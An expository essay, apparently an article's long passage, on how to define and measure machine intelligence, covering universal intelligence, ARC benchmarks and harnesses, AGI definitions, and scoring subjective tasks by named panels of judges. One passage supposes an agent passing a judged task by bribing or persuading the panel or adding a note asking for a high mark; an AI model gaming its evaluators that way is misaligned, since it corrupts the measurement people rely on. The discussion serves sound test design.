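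Deep Blue scores below the basic learner because it plays only chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, so they suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

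### Whether anyone's opinion affects the score

Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". This is right in the sense that nobody has to judge how well an agent performs, but they concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

However, a measure that needs no outside judgement of task quality can still include environments in which an agent's work is judged. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, remark that the framework can express practically any problem, "from playing a game of chess to writing an award-winning novel". Legg and Hutter count creativity, like consciousness, emotion and free will, only to the extent that it affects performance, but they expect creativity, suitably defined, to help an agent adapt to difficult environments.

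A novel can't win an award without a jury. If a computer could in principle simulate people, some program describes an environment in which a jury reads the agent's novel and rewards the agent. That environment is in the sum but contributes almost nothing. Even if a program could describe the jury in 1,000 bits, which is surely far too few, the environment's weight would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

The sum also includes a jury that prefers bad novels. Reversing a reward takes only a short addition to the program, so the two juries have broadly similar weights. An agent that always wrote good novels would please one jury and disappoint the other. To do well with both, it would have to learn from the rewards which kind of novel its jury preferred. An agent therefore scores higher on universal intelligence for discovering what earns reward, with no special credit for writing well.

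This is a consistent way to keep judges out of the definition. But people who say a machine can write a good story usually mean more than that it could learn to please any given reader. The definition covers the ability to learn what a reader wants and does not settle which readers, if any, are right about what is good.

### Other definitions that need no judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed a measure called *optimisation power* in 2008. It depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one an agent achieved, and a smaller share gives a higher score. The score, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that share. Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes gives 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Reaching the top half gives 1 bit.

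Measuring optimisation in bits requires no reward signal, but it does require a ranking of outcomes. In chess, the rules provide one. But if an author writes 1,024 drafts of a story and picks her favourite, she has achieved 10 bits of optimisation by her own ranking. If her editor thinks half the drafts are at least as good as the one she picked, she has achieved only 1 bit by his. The result depends on whose preferences are used, even though the arithmetic is objective.

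The goal could also stay outside the agent, as a scoring rule that the agent never sees. A thermostat scores well on keeping a room at 20°C and badly on nearly everything else. To measure how general an agent is, testers modify it for each goal, for example by instructing, training or rebuilding it, and record how well it does. They discount each success by the size of the modification and add up the results over all the goals. A thermostat would have to be rebuilt to play chess, so its success at chess would count for very little. A person's success would be discounted much less, because a person needs only a page of rules.

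This definition works for agents that have no way of receiving a reward. It also fits the ordinary idea that a system is more general if it needs less help with each new job. But somebody has to decide how to measure the size of a modification, how steeply to discount it and how much weight to give each goal. It isn't obvious, for example, whether adding a page of rules is a bigger modification than giving a screw a quarter-turn. Somebody also has to write the scoring rule for a goal such as producing a good story.

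Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, removes goals from the definition entirely. Choi defines a system's *intelligence density* as

I = log N / C

where C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, and N is the number of independent outputs that it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone to describe the other more briefly.

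A table of single-digit products, for example, has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 divided by 700, or about 0.01. A table of 100 × 100 products has a density below a thousandth, because the storage grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries. Choi estimates that the method of long multiplication takes about 800 bits, however long the numbers are. For numbers of *n* digits its density is about 6.6n/800, which grows without limit as *n* increases. Choi says that a system using this method "knows" multiplication, while a table only memorises it.

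This separates a calculating system from a lookup table, which universal intelligence is designed not to do. But Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The objection applies to comparing systems by density. It is weaker against Choi's distinction between knowing and memorising, which depends on whether the density keeps growing, not on how high it is.

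Choi claims that the measure requires no observer, because whether two outputs are independent is a fact about Kolmogorov complexity. That is a reasonable answer for independence, but independent outputs aren't necessarily correct. A program that multiplies two numbers and then adds 1 gives a wrong answer every time, yet its density is almost the same as that of a program that multiplies correctly.

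Choi accepts this consequence. The formula "makes no reference to correctness", and Choi calls a system that generalises but gets things wrong "poorly calibrated" rather than unintelligent. Choi also admits that a source of truly random output technically passes the test, and appeals to correctness to decide whether a system's output is directed at anything. Elsewhere, though, Choi describes knowing a domain as being able to produce correct outputs across an unlimited range of inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which doesn't distinguish between the two multiplication programs.

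In arithmetic, the subject itself determines which outputs are correct, but Choi says that correctness in creative work depends on a population of evaluators, whom one might specify through data about their preferences. Choi's formula therefore avoids observers by leaving out success, and a version that included success would again need readers to evaluate a story.

### Tests based on the idea

Universal intelligence can't be used directly as a test because no program can compute K. One solution is to use a measure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This measure is computable, and under it a short program that takes a very long time to run no longer counts as simple.

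The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo helped to develop in the late 1990s, uses Levin's measure to grade puzzles like those in an IQ test. Two of the items ask for the next letter in a series:

- Complexity 9: a, d, g, j, … (answer: m)
- Complexity 12: a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (answer: g)

The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between one series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and another that moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). The test's designers used only series whose simplest pattern was clearly simpler than any other, so that each had a clear answer. This also made the answers depend less on the choice of reference machine.

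Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, report that people's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. This is some evidence that a test based on a formal measure of complexity can capture much of what psychologists measure, at least in humans. But Dowe and P. Sanghi had shown in 2003 that specialised programs could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test covers perhaps only part of intelligence. The C-test also lets people act only by writing down answers.

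They therefore proposed an interactive version, the *anytime test*. Examiners can stop it whenever they like and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The examinee could be a human, an animal, a program or an extraterrestrial, and could be very fast or very slow. They illustrated the setting with a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana if it presses the matching button out of three.

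Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had to be stricter about the environments to get useful results in a reasonable time. An environment must distinguish between better and worse agents, respond to actions immediately, and have a balanced expected score so that the results can be combined fairly. The test adapts to the examinee's level. It also gives complex environments more weight than universal intelligence does. A large enough increase in that weight would put B ahead of A in the toy example above, even if both agents performed exactly as before.

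Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original definition. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. Each program acts as an environment, taking in the agent's actions and putting out observations and rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so simple environments appear more often and a plain average of the agent's rewards already gives them more weight. They call this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

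They have to make several compromises. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, since no method can always tell whether a program will ever stop. They also replace the limit on total reward with trials of a fixed length, in which each reward lies between −100 and 100. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so each environment has an equally likely opposite and an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. As with the two juries, an agent can't do well in both versions by having fixed preferences about what to do, so it has to learn from the rewards.

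Legg and Veness point out that a simple language like BF favours small abstract and logical problems, similar to those in some IQ tests. A more complicated reference machine could include three-dimensional space and basic physics, but it would be much harder to build.

In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a program the same test, based on Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's proposals. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. It scored about as well as the people did. Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, so the test doesn't measure most of what we ordinarily mean by human intelligence.

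The environments may have been too easy, or the sessions too short, for people to show what they could do. In that case a harder test might separate them from the program. But the result also fits Legg and Hutter's suggestion that human abilities are quite specialised. People are good at dealing with objects, language and other people, and a test made of abstract symbols gives them little chance to use those skills. Fixing that would require different kinds of tasks, not just harder ones.

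## The view that objective tests should cover a human range of tasks

A test that is fair to people has to include the kinds of tasks people do. Some psychologists and AI researchers therefore choose tasks that people can understand and learn, rather than trying to cover every possible environment. They still keep judges out of the scoring, and they decide what counts as success before anyone starts.

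### Marking against agreed answers

In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as the "maximal capacity" of someone's perceptual and cognitive processes to deal with a task that is novel and standardized and has what they call veridical scoring. Their definition of machine intelligence is the same, except that computational algorithms replace those processes.

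"Maximal" refers to what people can do at their best, since many don't use their full ability in daily life. "Standardized" means everyone gets the same instructions and procedure. "Novel" means people haven't practised the task. In one study, two students practised memorising strings of digits for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, whereas a typical adult manages about seven. By this definition, they became experts without becoming more intelligent. Other researchers found that training people to remember digits didn't even help them remember letters.

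*Veridical scoring* means marking against widely agreed criteria that are objective and verifiable. Gignac and Szodorai say that all valid intelligence tests use it. They give the example of a multiple-choice vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", whose correct answer is "Having more than one possible meaning or interpretation." A machine can mark the question, so a marker's mood or standards can't affect the result.

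But they also say that the answer is correct because language experts recognise it and agree on it. An expert who said that "ambiguous" meant "angry" would be wrong, so the judgement isn't arbitrary. However, the experts are reporting how people use a word, and if that use changed, the answer key would have to change too, whereas the answer to 7 × 8 would not. Veridical scoring therefore covers some answers that are mind-independent and others that are only observer-independent, like the value of a banknote. It removes human judgement from the marking, but not the judgement that went into the answer key before the test.

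Relying on human judgement to decide which answers are correct does little harm when nearly everyone agrees. The word "nonplussed" is harder to test, because some people use it to mean bewildered and others to mean unimpressed. A test author can choose one meaning or leave the word out. The second option is sensible, but then the need for agreement affects which abilities the test measures.

Some tests also require someone to judge whether an answer matches the key. In the Story Recall test, which Gignac and Szodorai suggest giving to language models, people hear a short story and retell it in their own words, immediately and again after 40 minutes. If the story says that a girl's dog escaped, the scorer has to decide whether "her pet ran off" counts as remembering it, though not whether the retelling is good.

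Writing a good story has no answer key. Gignac and Szodorai recommend the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities to AI researchers, and that model includes reading and writing among its broad abilities. A test with veridical scoring can cover comprehension and spelling, but not whether the prose is worth reading. Anyone who accepts their definition has to say either that writing well isn't part of intelligence or that it is a part no valid test can measure.

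### How a system got its skill

Novelty is also central to *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argues that we can infer little about a machine's intelligence from its skill at a task unless we know how it acquired the skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. This reasoning doesn't work for a program, because its developers can give it skill by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of training data.

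Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, the program could play well without being able to do anything else. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

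Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks. For each task, the formula is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three terms against the shortest program that does the task well enough, which we can call the solution. Each term is an amount of information, expressed as a fraction of the solution's length.

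*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system already has before training. A chess program with good opening moves built in has high priors for chess. Knowledge of cookery would add almost nothing to those priors.

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up step by step. Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a course, and a slow learner needs all 100. All 100 steps count as experience for the slow learner, but only the first 10 count for the fast learner, because the rest contain nothing new to it.

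*Generalisation difficulty* depends on how far the training examples fall short of what the system will need later. It is the fraction of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the shortest program that gets all the training examples right.

In one of Chollet's examples, a system has to label numbers as true or false. In training, it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both but fails on the next number, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. If the shortest rule that fits the training examples also works on every later example, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score.

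Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.3 of experience, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs 0.8, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. On this task, the second system counts as half as intelligent as the first, although both would get the same score on an exam after training.

The full definition averages over all tasks in the scope, weighting each by its value. *On the Measure of Intelligence* acknowledges that these values are subjective, as is the skill level at which a system counts as having solved a task. The definition also doesn't specify how each response is scored, so a reader's marks for a story would fit the formula as well as the result of a chess game. Chollet's test does without human judges because of the tasks he chose rather than his definition.

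### Why Chollet chose human tasks

Chollet thinks every measure of intelligence needs a scope, because even human intelligence is quite specialised. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and climbing too, so we can sensibly talk about general fitness, but being fit wouldn't help anyone on the surface of Venus.

Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically unable to do it in four.

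Psychologists usually validate intelligence tests by checking whether scores predict things that people value, such as success at school. Chollet concludes that researchers who want to build general AI should measure it on human tasks and against human performance.

### Puzzles that a computer can mark

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task gives an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. One rule completes a symmetrical pattern, and another extends a diagonal line until it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second from scratch, including choosing its size. A computer can mark the answer by comparing it with the correct grid. Every cell must match, but the test-taker has three tries.

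People made most of the tasks by hand. If a program had generated them, a developer could have beaten the test by working out how that program operated. The people who made the tasks also decided which answers were correct. A small set of examples can fit more than one rule, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10 or with 58. Chollet allowed three tries partly because a task might be slightly ambiguous.

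However, other people arrive at the same answers independently, so the answers aren't just the authors' whims. Chollet had three people with high IQs attempt the original tasks, and each task was solved by at least one of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks from the first version. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, every task was solved by at least two members of the public.

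Chollet also tried to limit what test-takers need to know. He relied on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things have goals, and how to handle small numbers and simple shapes. The tasks contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet admits that psychologists still don't know exactly what knowledge is innate.

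Keeping the tasks novel is harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which colour. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning, which strongly suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material. By Gignac and Szodorai's standard, its score would partly reflect achievement rather than intelligence.

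### Games with a human baseline

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses simple video games instead of grid puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The software detects when the player has completed a level, so this version needs no human judge either.

The score depends on how many actions an AI system takes compared with a human baseline. For each level it completes, its score is:

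(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The designers squared the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions to penalise inefficient play more heavily. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent instead of 50, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent instead of 10. The designers also limited the extra credit for beating the baseline and gave later levels more weight, so the fifth level of a game counts five times as much as the first. People chose all these rules, even though a computer can apply them.

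People also provide the baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level, so people who got stuck don't affect it.

The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison because it was explaining its own models' low scores, but it based the estimate on the official records of people's games.

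### What counts as the agent

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest-scoring AI model was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with 0.5 per cent. The foundation's policy was to test models without a specialised *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use, out of concern that people could put their own solutions into the harness. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

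However, even a minimal set-up needs some software, which can also affect the score. OpenAI found that the official set-up discarded its model GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest parts of a game's record when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead, which raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

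In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on a set of games that the foundation doesn't publish, for different settings of how much the model reasons:

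| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

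Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, still a large improvement.

Neither score depended on anyone's opinion of how well Astra played. The scores differ because the agents differ. It isn't obvious whether the memory system OpenAI designed is part of the agent or outside help.

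ARC Prize says that the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its own company designed for it. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer to me, at least on memory, because a human player can remember what she was thinking one move ago. The Standard harness is more like making her rely on written notes.

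In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code, and it built programs to solve mazes and predict patrol movements. The foundation treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation still doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation's definition also covers writing a good story, since humans can learn to do that, but the test doesn't measure it.

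### Definitions of AGI based on people

Two other definitions of AGI measure machines against people more directly. Dan Hendrycks and others, in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), base theirs on a psychometric battery, a set of tests of different mental abilities, like those psychologists give to people. Morris and others, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), use percentiles of skilled adults. A translation program at the 90th percentile, for example, would translate better than 90 per cent of adults with that skill.

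People use judgement to choose the tests in a battery, weight them and write the answer keys. Marking requires no further judgement if every question has a key, but it is hard to write a key for an essay question.

To measure a program by percentiles of skilled adults, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide which adults count as skilled. A percentile doesn't define what makes one performance better than another, so somebody has to specify that too. Game results are enough to rank chess players, but somebody has to compare novels to put a program at the 90th percentile of novelists. Human judgement can therefore affect the choice of tasks, the success criterion and the scoring.

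Gignac and Szodorai object to defining AGI as a human level of ability or as a list of capabilities, and they put the definition by Morris and others in the second group. In psychology, general intelligence means the g-factor, and the pattern of correlations behind it appears among people at every level of ability. Gignac and Szodorai propose defining AGI the same way, as whatever different AI systems' scores on a wide range of tasks have in common.

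Gignac and Szodorai cite two unpublished studies that found such a pattern. In one, the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. In the other, a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation among 1,232 models on 22 tasks. Gignac and Szodorai say that "artificial general achievement" might be a better name for the pattern, since the models may have trained on similar material. Their definition doesn't require machines to match people, but we can't use it to judge whether a single system is an AGI, because the pattern only exists across many systems.

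### The objection that these tests are human-centred

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't centre on humans, and by that standard a test made of human tasks is biased. A machine or animal could be very good at things that people can't do or have never thought of, and the test wouldn't measure those abilities. Chollet himself says that people are bad at recognising unfamiliar kinds of intelligence. For example, an octopus's camouflage is complex and highly adaptable, but people don't see it as intelligent because it isn't like anything they do. A definition that only counted human tasks would also leave out abilities like this.

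Chollet replies that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary." He thinks we can only measure intelligence over a definite scope, and that human tasks are the only scope we can currently assess meaningfully. He accepts, though, that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* adds that the human mind is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

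This is a good reason for AI researchers to start with human tasks, especially if they want machines that are useful to people, but it doesn't show that intelligence has to be relative to human tasks. Chollet's formula would work just as well with tasks that suit an octopus, if somebody could specify them. Gignac and Szodorai report that researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, so a range of tasks doesn't have to be human to be useful. But if each species has its own range of tasks, we can't use the scores to judge whether an octopus is more intelligent than a dog.

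## Turning a subjective task into the judgement of a named panel

People can learn to write good stories, so a test that covers a human range of tasks ought to include story-writing, but nobody can write an answer key for it. One solution is to leave readers' opinions as they are and change what the task asks for. "Write a good short story" becomes:

*Produce a text that panel P, asked question Q under procedure R, scores at least T.*

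Suppose P is five fiction editors, Q is "How good is this short story, from 1 to 10?", and T is 6. Under R, the editors read the text separately and someone averages their scores. Each score is an opinion, but if the average is 6.4, the text has passed, and even a reader who hates the story can confirm this by checking the average. Similarly, people can disagree about whether a man committed a murder while agreeing that the jury convicted him.

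A task rewritten like this is a *restated task*. The judges, together with their question, procedure and rule for combining answers, are a *named panel*. The result is observer-independent, because everyone who looks at the score sheets will find the same average, though it isn't mind-independent, because it consists of what the five editors thought. The editors are now part of the environment, like an opponent in chess, whose moves also depend on taste and mood without making the winner a matter of opinion.

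The choice between "scores" and "would score" in the task's wording matters because the editors' average is on record only if they have read the text. Otherwise, any claim about their average is a prediction, and there may be no single score they would have given, only a range of likely ones. A test therefore needs editors who actually read the text, but a definition can use the hypothetical version and measure success by the probability that the panel would pass the text.

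### What the task has to specify

"Five fiction editors" could mean five particular people or any five people who do that job. If the test names particular people, nobody can repeat it once one of them dies or retires. Drawing editors at random lets anyone repeat the test, but an agent may then pass with one panel and fail with the next.

The question needs exact wording too. An editor might give a story 8 for quality and still say no to "Would you publish this?" because her readers would dislike it.

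The date matters because tastes change. Many reviewers disliked *Moby-Dick* when it came out in 1851, and critics of the 1920s called it a masterpiece. Panels from the two periods would probably have scored the same text very differently, and each score would have been a fact about the panel that gave it.

The task description also has to specify what the judges know. Editors may read a story more generously if a famous writer's name is on it, or less generously if they know a machine wrote it. Blinding the judges by removing the name prevents this unless they can identify the author from the style.

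Finally, the agent must not be able to pass by influencing the panel. An agent could otherwise bribe the editors, or spend a year persuading them that the best stories are the kind it writes. The task should therefore specify the panel as it was before the agent could influence it. In practice, testers can keep the editors away from the agent and show them only the text.

This still allows some influence, because a story is supposed to affect its readers. A note on the last page asking for a high mark might affect them too, so the rules have to specify whether such a note is allowed. If the test involves many stories, the judges will also change as they read. After forty stories by one author, a judge may be bored with the style or have learned to like it. Using new judges for each story avoids this.

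### Combining the scores

Suppose the five editors score one story 6, 7, 4, 8 and 5, and another 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5. Whether each story passes depends on how the task combines the scores.

| Rule | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is at least 6 | Passes (6.0) | Fails (5.6) |
| A majority give at least 6 | Passes (3 of 5) | Passes (3 of 5) |
| Nobody gives less than 5 | Fails (one gives 4) | Passes |

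The first story does better under the mean and worse under the minimum score, although the editors' opinions are the same. With a mean, one judge's high score can offset another's low one. Using the minimum score gives every judge a veto, which might suit a school choosing a story that no parent will complain about. Whoever sets the task has to choose the rule before seeing the scores, or she could choose the one that makes her preferred story win.

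Asking judges to rank stories instead of scoring them causes another problem. Suppose three judges rank stories X, Y and Z:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer story X to story Y, so X beats Y by two votes to one. Judges 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, so Y beats Z. But judges 2 and 3 prefer Z to X, so Z beats X. Each judge's ranking is consistent, yet every story loses to one of the others. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

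The task "Write the story this panel likes best" may therefore have no answer. A knockout contest would still produce a winner, but it would depend on the order of the matches. If X meets Y first, X wins and then loses to Z, but if Y meets Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. Using a fixed pass mark avoids the cycle, and so does comparing every story with the same reference story and counting how many judges prefer it to the reference.

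### How many judges

Another panel of the same kind might give different scores. Legg and Hutter say a good intelligence test should be repeatable, giving the same person about the same score each time, and they note that chance affects scores less on longer tests. Adding judges to a panel similarly reduces the effect of chance.

Charles Spearman and another psychologist, William Brown, each published a formula for the size of this effect in 1910. If *r* is the reliability of a single judge, then

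reliability of *k* judges = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A single-judge reliability of 0.4 means that two judges' scores for a large set of stories have a correlation of 0.4. The formula gives a reliability of 2 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.77, for five such judges and 4 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.87, for ten.

If 40 per cent of the variation in a judge's scores comes from taste that all the judges share, and 60 per cent from her own quirks and moods, averaging five judges' scores leaves the shared part at 0.4 and cuts the rest to a fifth of 0.6, which is 0.12. The shared part is then 0.4 out of 0.52, or 77 per cent of the variation in the averaged score.

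The formula assumes that the judges' quirks are independent. If they discuss the stories before scoring, one persuasive judge can pass her quirks on to the others, and a panel of five may be little better than one. The formula also counts shared prejudice as shared taste, for example when ten editors agree very reliably because they all look down on science fiction.

Even a reliable panel can make unreliable decisions near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and a story would average 6.5 across all editors of this kind. If a single judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, all the judges are equally strict, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a panel of five would fail the story about 24 per cent of the time and a panel of ten about 15 per cent.

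### The panel as an environment

The restated task fits easily into universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards in all computable environments. The environment starts by sending the agent the brief as an observation. The agent's actions are the characters of its story, followed by an action that submits it. The environment then puts the text before the panel and pays a reward of 1 if the combined score is at least T, and 0 otherwise. The total reward never exceeds 1, as the definition requires, and the value of agent π in this environment is

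V(π, μ) = the probability that the panel scores π's text at least T

The definition covers only environments that a program can describe, so the program has to simulate the editors, using randomness to model their moods. A simulated panel has one advantage over a real one, which is that the program can restart it for every story, so the agent never meets a judge it has already influenced.

As with the jury for the novel, human judges make the environment so complex that its weight, 2^(−K(μ)), is tiny. Suppose, generously, that a 300-page book could capture everything about how one editor reads. At 2,000 characters a page, the book would have 600,000 characters. According to Legg and Hutter, people's knowledge of the world lets them compress English to about one bit per character, so the book would take about 600,000 bits. The environment's weight would then be 1 divided by a number with about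 180,000 digits.

By comparison, an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, so an agent that collects 0.001 less reward there loses about a millionth of a point. That loss would be larger than the difference in score between pleasing the panel every time and never pleasing it.

Adding up the weights of all possible panels doesn't help much. Although there are many panels, each one's program must include the code needed to simulate a human reader, and the length of that shared code limits their combined weight.

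### Adding background knowledge

Legg and Hutter mention a possible remedy in their survey of intelligence tests. To make a test reflect knowledge of the world, they suggest replacing K(μ) with K(μ|D), where D is a body of background knowledge such as Wikipedia. K(μ|D) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment when the program can consult D without D counting toward its length. A program that prints *Hamlet* normally has to contain the play, but if D is a library that includes it, the program only has to specify which book to copy.

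Wikipedia covers the English language, the history of fiction and a good deal about what people enjoy, so it should shorten the description of an editor. But the weight stays negligible unless the description becomes extremely short. If D supplied 99.9 per cent of the 600,000 bits, 600 would remain, and the weight would be about 1 in 10¹⁸¹. Those 600 bits might describe how this editor differs from a typical reader, which an encyclopedia is unlikely to cover.

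For a panel to have a substantial weight, D has to contain something very close to the panel itself. If D included complete simulations of 1,024 panels, picking one would take 10 bits. If setting up the task took another 20 bits, the weight would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, which is small but far larger than 1 in 10¹⁸¹. However, the panels would have this weight only because somebody chose to put them into D, and a different author could have chosen other panels.

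The remedy also raises the weight of panels with the opposite taste, because reversing a stored panel's verdicts takes only a few extra bits. As with the two juries, an agent that always wrote what one panel liked would do badly with the opposite panel.

So using K(μ|D) can give panels significant weight, but whoever chooses D in effect chooses that weight. A tester who wants to include story-writing could more simply drop the universal weights and assign one to the restated task directly. Researchers who use panels in practice do something like this.

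### Amabile's judges

Psychologists who study creativity faced the same difficulty. Teresa Amabile, in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982), defined a product as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". Appropriate observers are people who know the field, such as artists for a collage or poets for a poem. This definition is response-dependent, like the one for colour, but experienced observers take the place of normal ones.

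In Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, everyone in a study does the same open-ended task with the same materials, such as making a collage from a set of paper shapes or writing a short poem with a given first line. The judges rate the creativity of the products separately, each seeing them in a different random order. Nobody tells the judges what creativity means or trains them to agree. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings only reflect how well made the products are.

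She tested the method in eight studies of schoolchildren and undergraduates, and most of the reliabilities for creativity were above 0.7. This is good evidence that panels can agree about creativity without a written rule. But these reliabilities are for whole panels, and individual judges agree much less. If ten judges have a combined reliability of 0.8, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.29 for a single judge.

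Amabile's judges rate the products relative to one another, not against the best work in the field. This suits an experiment that compares children who expected a prize with children who didn't, but it means that a 6 among children's collages isn't comparable to a 6 among professional ones. A restated task that uses this method has to specify the other works being rated as well as the judges, because an agent could get a higher score if the other works were worse.

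### Experts comparing office work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses panels to measure how well AI models do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, editors and private detectives. People with at least four years' experience in each occupation wrote the tasks from their own work. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to produce a guide to handling reservations that is designed well enough for colleagues to use in print.

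Anyone could verify some mistakes in such a guide, but whether it is easy to follow is more a matter of opinion. The researchers therefore gave other experts in the same occupation the request, its accompanying files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and asked them to rank the work and explain their choices. A model succeeds at a task if an expert judges its work at least as good as the human professional's. In the terms used above, P is people in the occupation, Q is which piece of work is better, R is a blinded comparison, and T is a tie.

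The grading used 220 of the tasks. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded every attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took roughly a working year of expert time.

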